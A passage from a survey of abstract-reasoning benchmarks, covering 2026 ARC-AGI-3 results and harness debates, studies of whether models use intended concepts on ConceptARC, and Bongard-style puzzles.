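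The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and stick to it. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. On ar25, it identified the mirrored movement central to the game, then went back to comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The scored runs hadn't returned GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize got it from a special run that asked the model to describe its thinking. Its reasoning in the scored runs may have been somewhat different.

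Scores rose sharply in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on the semi-private games on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had finished before, four of them at least as efficiently as people. The model translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers hadn't seen a model do.

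### What should a model remember between moves?

Five days after Opus 5's result, OpenAI argued that ARC Prize's harness had held OpenAI's model back. A harness is the software that sends a language model each grid and carries out the action it chooses, and the model can't play a game without one. ARC Prize deliberately kept its harness simple. It told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win, gave it no tools, and carried each of the model's replies forward to the next turn.

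But a reasoning model does most of its thinking privately before it replies, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the short notes beside them, but not the plans that led to them, so it had to work out much of the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit in that space, and a game can easily take 200 actions.

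OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

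The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set. If that ratio also held with OpenAI's settings, 38.3% would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private games, which is less than Opus 5 scored without those settings. The conversion is rough, but it shows that OpenAI's result didn't put Sol ahead.

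ARC Prize chose a common minimal interface because it wants to measure how general a model is, and a clever harness can contain much of its designers' own intelligence. In early tests, it had researchers build harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that such gains don't carry over reliably to new games. It also wanted to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and it expects a future general AI to manage without special help.

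In his reply to OpenAI, François Chollet still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. But he accepted general settings, which the minimal interface had also excluded, if any customer can use them and the company hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted "a potential parity issue" because companies offer different settings, but he thought it tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

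OpenAI had the better argument about what the low score meant. Human testers didn't have to forget their reasoning after every key press, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning is a strange basis for comparing the model with people. The erasure also makes ARC Prize's earlier analysis harder to interpret, because a model that completes a level without learning the game may have lost reasoning that would have helped it. But lost reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 4.7 carried its wrong idea about clicking in ka59 from one level to the next. The official harness also lets a model keep anything it writes in its reply, so it tests whether the model writes down what it will need later, which is a real skill but a different one from learning a game.

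Under its testing policy, ARC Prize now reports two scores. One uses the minimal Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses the Provider Adapter harness, which includes the context-management features each company designed for its model. For OpenAI's models, these features keep the private reasoning available between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and shorten long histories through compaction.

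### GPT-6 Astra and the December standings

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games. The harness made a larger difference than the amount of reasoning did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
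| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% even with reasoning turned off. With the Standard harness, it scored twice as high with reasoning off as it did at the low setting. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At the low setting, the model does some of its thinking in private reasoning, which the harness discards.

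The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 ($342 per game) compared with $26,000 ($475 per game) for the best Standard run. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, so most of the difficulty had been in reaching that understanding.

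Astra's visible notes show how it kept track of a game. On s5i5, a public game in which the player lengthens and shortens bars, it wrote the plan `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are bar colours. Another note, `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`, records where to click for each operation. On wa30, it noted the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. These notes are much shorter than a list of the grid's 4,096 cells but contain what matters for the next move. Astra invented the notation while playing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

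By December, several companies' models scored close to the maximum when they used an adapter. All the scores below are for the semi-private games. The GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 results are from before ARC Prize introduced the adapter. The December figures come from Faisal, except Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, which comes from ARC Prize's results table.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
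|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not named) |

The ranking depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with an adapter and Fable 5.2 leads without one, so Fable 5.2 seems to be better at writing down what it will need. Better software can't account for all the progress since March, because the best score in the Standard column, which uses the minimal interface, rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about nine months.

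Models with similar scores on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 can score very differently on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. Part of the gap may come from the harness, which the results table doesn't list. Even so, the ability to infer a rule from given examples evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can find the examples it needs.

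### Writing the rules as a program

Outside ARC Prize's official tests, some researchers let models write and run code while they play. This allows a more thorough version of the propose-and-test loop that worked on grid puzzles. The model writes its theory of the game as a program that takes a grid and an action and predicts the next grid. It then checks the program's predictions against the result of every move so far. A mismatch means the theory is wrong and shows where. Once the program reproduces the whole history, the model can use it to search for a sequence of moves that leads to the goal, and play only that sequence in the real game.

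*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a program has an advantage over written notes because a rule in prose can't be executed, which leaves the model no mechanical way to check it against past moves. Opus 4.7's note about teleporting could have stayed in its history forever, while a program based on the same idea would eventually have made a wrong prediction. The method also suits the scoring rule, because moves the model tries inside its own program don't count as actions.

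Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built this procedure into a harness called Schema. It has one tool for testing the program against the recorded history and another for searching for plans. They report 98.98% on the public set with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For both figures, they replayed any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The replays used Fable 5 for the Claude figure and a higher reasoning effort for the GPT-5.6 Sol figure. ARC Prize's human testers had one attempt.

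*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler harness, from Duke University, that records every grid, action and result in a text file and lets the model search the file with code. Its instructions are about 30 lines long and don't tell the model to write a program that simulates the game, but models often did. In the public game m0r0, the player controls two blocks in a maze. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for how both blocks move, added switches to it when they appeared in later levels, and found routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% when it had the same coding tools but no record.

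Over all 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game, the record raised GPT-5.5's average from 24.0% to 41.2%. Fox and colleagues then removed tools to see which ones mattered. The model scored 23.1% when it could only read the file, 27.2% when it could also search the text, and 38.3% when it could also run Python. A complete record therefore helped little until the model could compute with it, which fits the explanation that the model benefits from checking theories against past moves. The record helped least in games such as cd82, where the current grid shows most of what a player needs.

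With Fable 5 and up to 2,000 actions per game, PRO-LONG scored 94.6% on the public set in a single run, and 97.4% after Fox and colleagues replayed some games and kept the better scores. Such selection can raise scores a lot, as with GPT-5.5, whose score rises from an average of 41.2% to 60.1% when only the best of five runs counts for each game.

ARC Prize's worry that harnesses don't carry over to new tasks applies less to PRO-LONG than to Schema, because recording everything isn't specific to these games. Fox and colleagues also tried PRO-LONG on NetHack, an old and very difficult dungeon game. GPT-5.6 played five games in a row and could consult the record of the earlier ones. Its best result of the five averaged 24.5% on a scale of progress through the dungeon, compared with 13.5% without the record. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, and in the maze game tu93 Astra wrote separate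 programs for navigation, combat and moving guards. But ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no computer to write programs on, or even a notepad, so such a result reflects a model together with its tools.

### Playing without the internet

The offline competition for ARC-AGI-3 uses the private games, and entrants must supply a model that fits on the organisers' hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56%. ARC Prize offered $700,000 to anyone whose system reached 100%, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, but nobody did.

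The same team also won a small preview contest in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. That entry used no language model. It trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those first, so it explored efficiently but did not work out the games' rules or goals. By June 2026 Tufa Labs had switched to an open language model with 27 billion parameters that plays by writing and running Python. This entry won the competition's first intermediate prize. According to ARC Prize, hand-made tools made it play worse, and the team credits its progress to better base models and to giving the model the grid as a picture.

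Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, close to the winning score. That leaderboard also uses hidden games, so the figure isn't comparable with the public-set results of Schema and PRO-LONG. The system tests its theories with short bursts of actions. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files, which remain available after the model's working memory fills up. Recording the rejected ideas addresses a weakness of the early models, which tended to return to theories the game had already contradicted. The system runs on a single graphics processor and finishes within nine hours.

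## Do models that solve ARC puzzles use the intended concepts?

An ARC score counts correct grids, which don't show what rule a model used. Public ARC-style tasks include answers but no written rules, and *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned the intended logic. To investigate, researchers have varied the puzzles around a single concept, asked models to state their rules, and examined activity inside the networks.

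### One concept in many puzzles

In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022), Odouard and Mitchell argued that understanding a concept means being able to use it in varied contexts. Their example is "barrier", which covers chain-link fences, high prices and entrance exams. When a machine recognises one case of a concept, somebody has to check whether it recognises the others. People tend to assume it would, because a person would.

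Solving a single ARC puzzle doesn't show that a program uses the intended concept. In one ARC task, the answer is the colour of the topmost stripe. A program could solve it by reading the grid from the first row down and returning the first colour it finds, but that method wouldn't help with a task that requires moving an object below a stripe. Odouard and Mitchell created variations on two concepts, "top and bottom" and "boundary", and tested the program that came second in the 2020 ARC competition. The program had already solved an original ARC task on each concept, but it solved four of the 14 variations on "top and bottom" and one of the 12 on "boundary".

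Those numbers are too small to prove much, and Odouard and Mitchell offer them only as an illustration. They also tested two neural networks trained on Raven-style matrices, in which the solver picks the missing figure in a 3 × 3 pattern. The networks scored 73% and 89% on ordinary test problems, but only 49% and 62% on 210 new problems about sameness, a concept which was also in their training problems.

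ConceptARC applies the same idea to ARC's format, with ten tasks for each of its 16 concepts. Moskvichev and colleagues kept the tasks simple because many of Chollet's are hard even for people, and failing a hard puzzle is weak evidence about whether a solver understands any one concept. They made every task by hand because they believed a program would have to understand a concept to produce interesting variations on it.

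When they published the benchmark in 2023, people were far ahead. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives overall accuracies of 91% for people, 52% for Wind's 2020 program and 25% for GPT-4. The results for single concepts, from the original paper, are more informative:

| Concept | People | Wind's program | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend to boundary | 93% | 77% | 7% |
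| Filled and not filled | 96% | 73% | 17% |
| Center | 94% | 50% | 33% |
| Order | 83% | 27% | 27% |
| Copy | 94% | 23% | 23% |

People did about equally well on every concept, while GPT-4 did badly on all of them. Wind's program scored 52% overall, but its scores on individual concepts ranged from 23% to 77%, presumably because its hand-written operations suited some concepts better than others.

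### What rules do the models state?

By 2025 the best reasoning models were about as accurate as people on ConceptARC. To find out whether the models solved the tasks the same way people did, Beger and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write a rule along with each answer. They compared these with rules from people, which the 2023 study had collected by asking participants to describe their solution after each correct answer.

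The team then classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, or incorrect. One task, where the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, produced an example of each.

- Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, which is the intended one.
- Gemini's was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. This fits every demonstration, but it isn't what the designers meant, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.
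- o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit the demonstrations.

Sorting rules this way takes judgement. Four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on an average of 85% of the rules.

The table compares how often each model drew the correct grid with how often it stated the intended rule, over all 480 test grids. The models could write and run Python code. The text figures for intended rules are calculated from the percentages that Beger and colleagues report separately for correct and incorrect grids.

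| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Pictures: correct grid | Pictures: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 slightly beat the human first-try accuracy of 73%, but 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Among people's correct answers whose rules the team could classify, about 9% had such a rule. The paper reports 7% because it includes answers with unclear rules in the total. Accuracy on text therefore overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended concept, by 18 and 14 percentage points respectively.

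Claude is an exception that the paper's summary omits. It stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced a grid scored as correct, partly because some of its grids were marked wrong only for their format. Counting those grids would raise its accuracy to 59.2%, but even that figure would hardly overstate its grasp of the concepts.

Many of the unintended rules relied on the numerals that stand for colours. In one puzzle about "above and below", o3 recoloured cells according to which colour had the higher number, which happened to work in both demonstrations. Other rules used a measurable stand-in for the concept. When the task was to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box (the smallest rectangle that contains it). This rule worked because a partly covered shape often has gaps, but it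 would fail if the shape on top were a thin cross. In this concept group, 71% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, compared with an average of 30% over all concepts.

A model's stated rule might not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid the model drew, and it did in over 90% of cases. For wrong grids, this suggests the model used the stated rule, because a rule that predicts a particular mistake probably contributed to it. The evidence is weaker for correct grids, because several different rules would produce the same one. The models' rules also changed from run to run. When the team repeated 48 test cases three times, only about 55% got a rule of the same class every time. One answer is therefore not enough to conclude that o3 has one concept and lacks another.

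The comparison with people isn't quite fair either, since people saw coloured pictures and had no numerals to exploit. Given tables of numerals, some might have taken the same shortcuts, but Beger and colleagues say nobody has tested this. They did test a model without numerals, by replacing the ten numerals with symbols such as `&` and `@`. The puzzles stayed the same, but GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues suspect the model had adapted to the usual format by training on ARC tasks. Symbols may also be harder for a language model to process for unrelated reasons, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much it had adapted.

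### Seeing the grid and finding the rule

When the puzzles are shown as pictures, accuracy instead understates how much the models understand. Gemini drew only 5.8% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged a grid's dimensions or put an object a cell or two out of place. Depending on the model, between 49% and 77% of the answers contained a visual error. When o3 could run Python, it used image-processing software to read the picture, and its accuracy at medium effort rose from 5.6% to 29.2%.

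In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) tested finding a rule separately from applying it. Each model wrote down a rule from either pictures or numerals, then applied it to numerals. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 45.5% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks with rules it had found in pictures and 42.5% with rules it had found in numerals. When o4-mini applied the same picture-derived rules to pictures instead of numerals, its accuracy fell to 25.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern. Pictures seem to help models slightly in finding the rule, but make it much harder to place every cell exactly, as ARC's scoring requires.

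Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, go further and argue that most failures on such puzzles are failures of perception. They had a model describe each picture in words separately, so that it couldn't compare them, and then solve the puzzle using the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, a simplified version with smaller grids, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 8% to 20%. They also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of the failures to misperceived pictures.

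The true share of failures due to perception may be lower. Wang and colleagues attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and perception comes first, so a failure counts only as misreading even if the model would also have missed the rule. Writing a description also involves deciding what the objects are, which is part of solving the puzzle. And GPT-4o still failed on four fifths of the Mini-ARC tasks after describing them. The evidence that perception is the main obstacle is stronger on another set of puzzles, where LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, went from 34.5% with its own descriptions to 82.5% with GPT-4o's, close to the 93% that GPT-4o reached alone. Most of the gap between the two models on that set evidently came from differences in perception.

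Some puzzles require the solver to recognise what a picture stands for, as well as where its cells are. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) presents 200 tasks in ARC's format about familiar things, such as ice that melts when it touches hot water, or rings that slide down a column until they get stuck. Eighty undergraduates answered 58% correctly with one try each. GPT-5.2, the best of four models from around the end of 2025, solved 48% with twelve tries. On the pulley tasks, Gemini 3 Pro always named a suitable analogy and solved 67%, while GPT-5.2 never named one and solved none. This suggests that GPT-5.2 failed to find the idea, not just to read the grid, though with only a few tasks per category the difference could be chance. The models ran at their default reasoning settings, which may explain why Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 7% of all the tasks.

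Visual perception matters less for the headline ARC scores, because nearly all of them come from tests that give models the grids as numerals. Gemini also received numerals when it sorted shapes by their colour numbers, so poor visual perception can't explain that rule.

### Five uses of one rule

Someone who has worked out a puzzle's rule can usually do more with it than fill in one grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether five recent models could do the same on the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They asked the models to write each rule as a program, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty example, and find a possible input for a given output grid.

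In the ordinary test, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got between 84% and 89% of the output grids right. They passed all five of the other tests on only 47%, 58% and 38% of the tasks, respectively. The ranking also changed, as Claude and Gemini were about equal on the ordinary test but 20 percentage points apart on this stricter measure. On 50 new tasks that the team made by hand, no model scored above 8%.

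Beger, Yi and Mitchell acknowledge that part of the drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). To see whether the variety of tests mattered, they retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with five attempts at a single kind of test. Variety therefore exposes some additional failures, but most of the failures look like ordinary unreliability, which repeating a single kind of test would also have revealed.

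They also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a program that solved the task's own examples but then got another test wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program in only 21% of cases. A low figure is partly to be expected, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a right program. The 21% may be more interesting, because in those cases the model consistently applied a rule that fitted the task's examples but differed from the one the designers had in mind.

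No one formally studied how people do on these tests, so it is hard to say how far 58% is below human performance. People also make mistakes, and many can't write a program for a rule.

### A hundred tasks for every concept

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that writes good variations on a concept, which Moskvichev and colleagues had doubted was possible three years earlier. The program builds each task from a layout (which objects appear and where), a selector (which of them change) and an action (what happens to them). In the inside-the-box puzzle, the layout is a closed box with loose blue squares, the selector picks the squares inside the box, and the action turns them red. If the selector picked the squares above the box instead, the puzzle would be about "above and below". People still supply the understanding by restricting which parts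 the program may combine for each concept, but they do this once per concept instead of once per task.

The resulting dataset, ConceptARC-100, has 100 tasks for each of the 16 concepts, or 1,600 in all. Every task has three demonstrations and ten test grids. The team reviewed all the tasks by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator correctly guessed which concept a task was about 97% of the time.

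They tested eight open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. These are the results of the best two on seven of the concepts:

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Extend to boundary | 80.7% | 76.9% |
| Above and below | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Inside and outside | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Order | 40.3% | 28.3% |
| Same and different | 36.3% | 44.1% |
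| Count | 33.3% | 27.5% |
| All 16 concepts | 63.5% | 58.0% |

The models did well where the answer depends on position and badly where they had to compare or count objects. The low counting scores may reflect the awkward way the number has to be drawn rather than trouble counting. Counting was one of o3's strong points in the original ConceptARC, where Beger and colleagues found that o3 got 80% of the counting grids right and people got 61%. Those puzzles usually ask for a small grid that contains only a bar, whereas the new ones show the count as coloured stripes on top of the input grid.

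Ten test grids per task also show how reliably a model applies a rule. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. Occasional slips don't explain this gap well. If the model had the correct rule in all of those 93% and was equally likely to get each grid right, it would need to solve about 87% of the grids in those tasks to complete 23% of all tasks. Its overall accuracy would then be about 81%, but it was 63.5%. In many tasks it must have solved far fewer than 87% of the grids, either because its rule covered only some of them or because they were hard to draw.

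Three demonstrations may be too few for some systems to infer a rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small vision network from scratch on the demonstrations alone, and it solved 17.6% of the test grids. When they gave it 24 demonstrations per task instead of three, it solved 77.4%, more than any of the language models, and got all ten grids right in 58% of the tasks. The network could evidently represent most of the rules once it had enough examples, but it usually couldn't identify the right rule from three.

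These results come from fairly small models. The team chose open-weight models so that others could reproduce the results, and none is close to the strongest systems. Even a later Qwen model of the same size scored less than half of what GPT-6.2 did on ARC-AGI-2. The leading models may show the same pattern of strengths, but their scores would almost certainly be different.

### Operations and concepts inside the network

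An advantage of models with open weights is that researchers can examine their internal workings. As a language model processes a puzzle, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the input so far. Mondorf and colleagues recorded these numbers at the end of the third demonstration to see which tasks the model represents as similar. They took a task, a second task with the same action and a third with a different action, and checked whether the first task's numbers were closer to the second's than to the third's, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

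In Qwen3.5-27B, the early layers grouped tasks mainly by layout, meaning how the grids look, and deeper layers grouped them mainly by action. At the layer where grouping by action was clearest, tasks with the same action were closer together 73.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for tasks with the same concept and 57.7% for tasks with the same selector. Inside-the-box would therefore tend to sit nearer to other recolouring puzzles than to other puzzles about being inside something. Visual resemblance doesn't fully explain the grouping by action, since restricting the comparison to tasks whose grids looked alike lowered the 73.4% figure only to 71.6%.

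This is good evidence that the model represents something more abstract than coloured cells, but much weaker evidence that it lacks the concept "inside". Any solver has to work out the action, and a person asked to sort the puzzles into piles might also start with "the ones where things change colour". The measurement also comes from when the model finishes reading, before it writes any of the reasoning in which it would try out rules. Mondorf and colleagues also point out that they haven't shown that the model uses these groupings. Testing that would require altering the numbers and seeing whether the answers change.

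### If an unintended rule works, is it a failure?

The argument that models don't use the intended concepts starts from the fact that a few examples never determine a single rule. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) shows an ARC task in which a red box turns blue when a line meets it. The demonstrations leave open whether the line must go through the box or only touch it, and a solver who picks the "wrong" reading has made no mistake in reasoning. Even the intended rule can be vague. In one ARC-AGI-1 task, each row of a 3 × 3 grid contains a grey cell whose position determines the row's new colour. RE-ARC's generator extends this to wider grids by dividing them into three regions, but ARC-GEN, another generator of new examples, produces only 3 × 3 grids. Both versions fit the demonstrations. Beger, Yi and Mitchell found that only about 3% of the models' programs still worked on RE-ARC's broader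 versions of the tasks, and they sensibly didn't count this against the models.

Beger and colleagues add that unfamiliar patterns can be what a scientist wants from a machine, for example in analyzing protein sequences.

People also miss the intended rule. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to ARC tasks. These programs are often shorter than the one for the target rule, which suggests that people tend to settle for something too simple. Some of the models' unintended rules are instead too elaborate. One of o3's rules trims every row to its shortest repeating pattern and then does the same for the columns, in a puzzle where a person would just see a repeated shape.

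One reason to think models use the intended concepts is that unintended rules work less often. In the text results, o3 drew the correct grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. (Both figures are calculated from percentages Beger and colleagues report.) Harder puzzles may produce both odd rules and wrong answers, which would account for some of the gap. The comparison is also somewhat circular, since a grid counts as correct only if it matches the designers' rule. But people made the test grids to illustrate an ordinary concept, and a rule that fails on nearly half of them is a poor substitute for that concept.

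*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a task where an unintended rule fits all five demonstrations but fails on the test grid. The solver has to draw a border of the right thickness. The intended rule derives the thickness from the geometry of the shapes. The other takes the larger of two numbers, the width of a gap and the difference between two colour codes, and makes the test border one cell too thick. Checking the rules against the demonstrations more carefully wouldn't have helped, because both pass. The solver needs some prior sense that a border's thickness has nothing to do with the numbers that happen to stand for colours.

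Whether a rule captures a concept seems to depend more on how widely it works than on how human it sounds. For one ConceptARC puzzle, Gemini's rule was roughly that magenta cells are outside a shape if they touch a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The team classed this as unintended because it relies on neighbouring cells and never mentions containment. Yet a mathematician might define "outside" in much the same way, and the rule would handle an L-shaped box correctly. It would fail on a solid 3 × 3 magenta square outside the shape, since the middle cell touches nothing black. The coordinate rule from the box puzzle sounds no stranger, but it fails whenever the box isn't a rectangle. Telling a concept from a shortcut therefore requires testing the rule on more cases, as Odouard and Mitchell proposed.

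## What do Bongard problems and Raven's matrices test that ARC does not?

Testing whether a solver has learned a concept or a shortcut requires cases where the two give different answers. An ARC task has such cases only if its designer thought to include them, whereas half of the images in a Bongard problem lack the concept. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published 100 of these puzzles in a 1967 book on pattern recognition, as a challenge for machines. The psychologist John Raven devised Raven's matrices in the 1930s as an intelligence test for people, and AI researchers have since generated more than a million similar puzzles to train and test neural networks.

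### Six images against six

A Bongard problem has twelve small black-and-white drawings. The six on the left share a property that none of the six on the right has, and the solver must say what it is. In problem 6, the left side has triangles and the right side has quadrilaterals.

The inside-the-box puzzle also works in this format. Here are two invented images from each side, with `#` for a wall and `b` for a small square:

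```
left side                      right side

# # # # # .    . . # # # #     # # # # . .    # # # # . .
# . . . # .    . . # . . #     # . . # . .    # . . # b .
# . b . # .    # # # . . #     # . . # . b    # . . # # #
# . . . # .    # . b . . #     # # # # . .    # . . . . #
# # # # # .    # # # # # #     . . . . . .    # # # # # #
```

The intended answer is that the square is inside the box in the left-hand images and outside it in the right-hand ones. In the last image, the square sits in the notch of an L-shaped box. The coordinate rule would group this image with the left-hand ones, so this image alone refutes it. The four images still allow another answer, "the square is left of the centre", which the other eight would have to rule out.

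ARC tasks also contain some contrast, since the squares outside the box stay blue. But a Bongard designer has six frames for cases that lack the concept, and near misses are a natural choice.

The images in a Bongard problem have no order, and none of them turns into another. The solver often has to work out what to look at before looking for a rule. Problem 19 separates shapes with a horizontal "neck" from shapes with a vertical one, and few people would think of describing a blob by its neck. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) regard inventing new visual features like this as the essence of the puzzles.

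### The answer is a sentence

In a Bongard problem, the answer is the rule itself, put into words, whereas an ARC solver only has to produce the right grid. Claude Sonnet 4's "second smallest numeral" rule earned full credit on ARC because the grid it produced was right. If the task had been a Bongard problem, a judge would have seen the rule.

This makes grading less exact, because several statements may separate the two sides correctly and someone has to decide whether a given wording is close enough. Langenfeld and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if two human raters both accepted it. A verbal answer also depends on vocabulary, which ARC was designed to avoid. Problem 4, for example, separates convex from concave shapes, a difference that is hard to describe without those words.

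A rule can be true of every image on one side of a Bongard problem and still be a bad answer. Mitchell describes a program by Stefan Depeweg and colleagues that searches for rules in a small formal language. If every image on the left has a triangle inside a circle, the rule "There are triangles or squares inside circles" is true of them all, but the program rejects it because no squares appear. The program also prefers shorter rules. It found a rule for 35 of the 39 problems that its language could handle. The other 61 needed shapes or relations that its designers hadn't included.

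### Generated drawings and photographs

A hundred puzzles are far too few to train a neural network, so Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020) generated 12,000 for *Bongard-LOGO*. A short program draws each figure by moving a pen through a series of lines and arcs. A line can be plain, zigzag, or made of small circles, squares or triangles.

In 3,600 of the problems, the concept is a particular sequence of strokes, and some counterexamples differ from it in only one stroke. Another 4,000 are about one or two of 627 shapes, such as a fan or a trapezoid. The remaining 4,400 are about abstract attributes such as symmetry or convexity.

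The other images in a problem determine which features are part of the concept. Zigzag lines matter in the stroke problems but not in the shape problems, where a trapezoid drawn with zigzag lines is still a trapezoid. One figure has four straight lines in one problem and six in another, because in the second problem a line crossed by another counts as two.

Nie and colleagues also changed the task so that the solver judges whether a new image fits the concept instead of stating the concept. A blind guess is therefore right half the time. Position, size and orientation never matter in Bongard-LOGO, so it can't include problems like Bongard's problem 8, in which the shapes are at the right of their frames in one set and at the left in the other.

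Later sets replaced drawings with photographs. The concepts in Bongard-HOI are interactions between people and objects, and those in Bongard-OpenWorld can be of any kind that appears in photographs from the web. Both sets therefore require knowledge of everyday things, while Bongard's geometric drawings mostly don't. The table follows a comparison in *RuleForge* by Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026), who built the largest set.

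| Set | Images | Problems | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard's originals | Drawings | 100 | State the rule |
| Bongard-LOGO | Generated shapes | 12,000 | Judge new images |
| Bongard-HOI | Photographs of people with objects | About 53,000 | Judge new images |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | Photographs from the web | 1,010 | Judge new images |
| Bongard-Forge100k | Generated scenes | 108,797 | Choose the rule, and state it |

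### Can a model recognise the concept it names?

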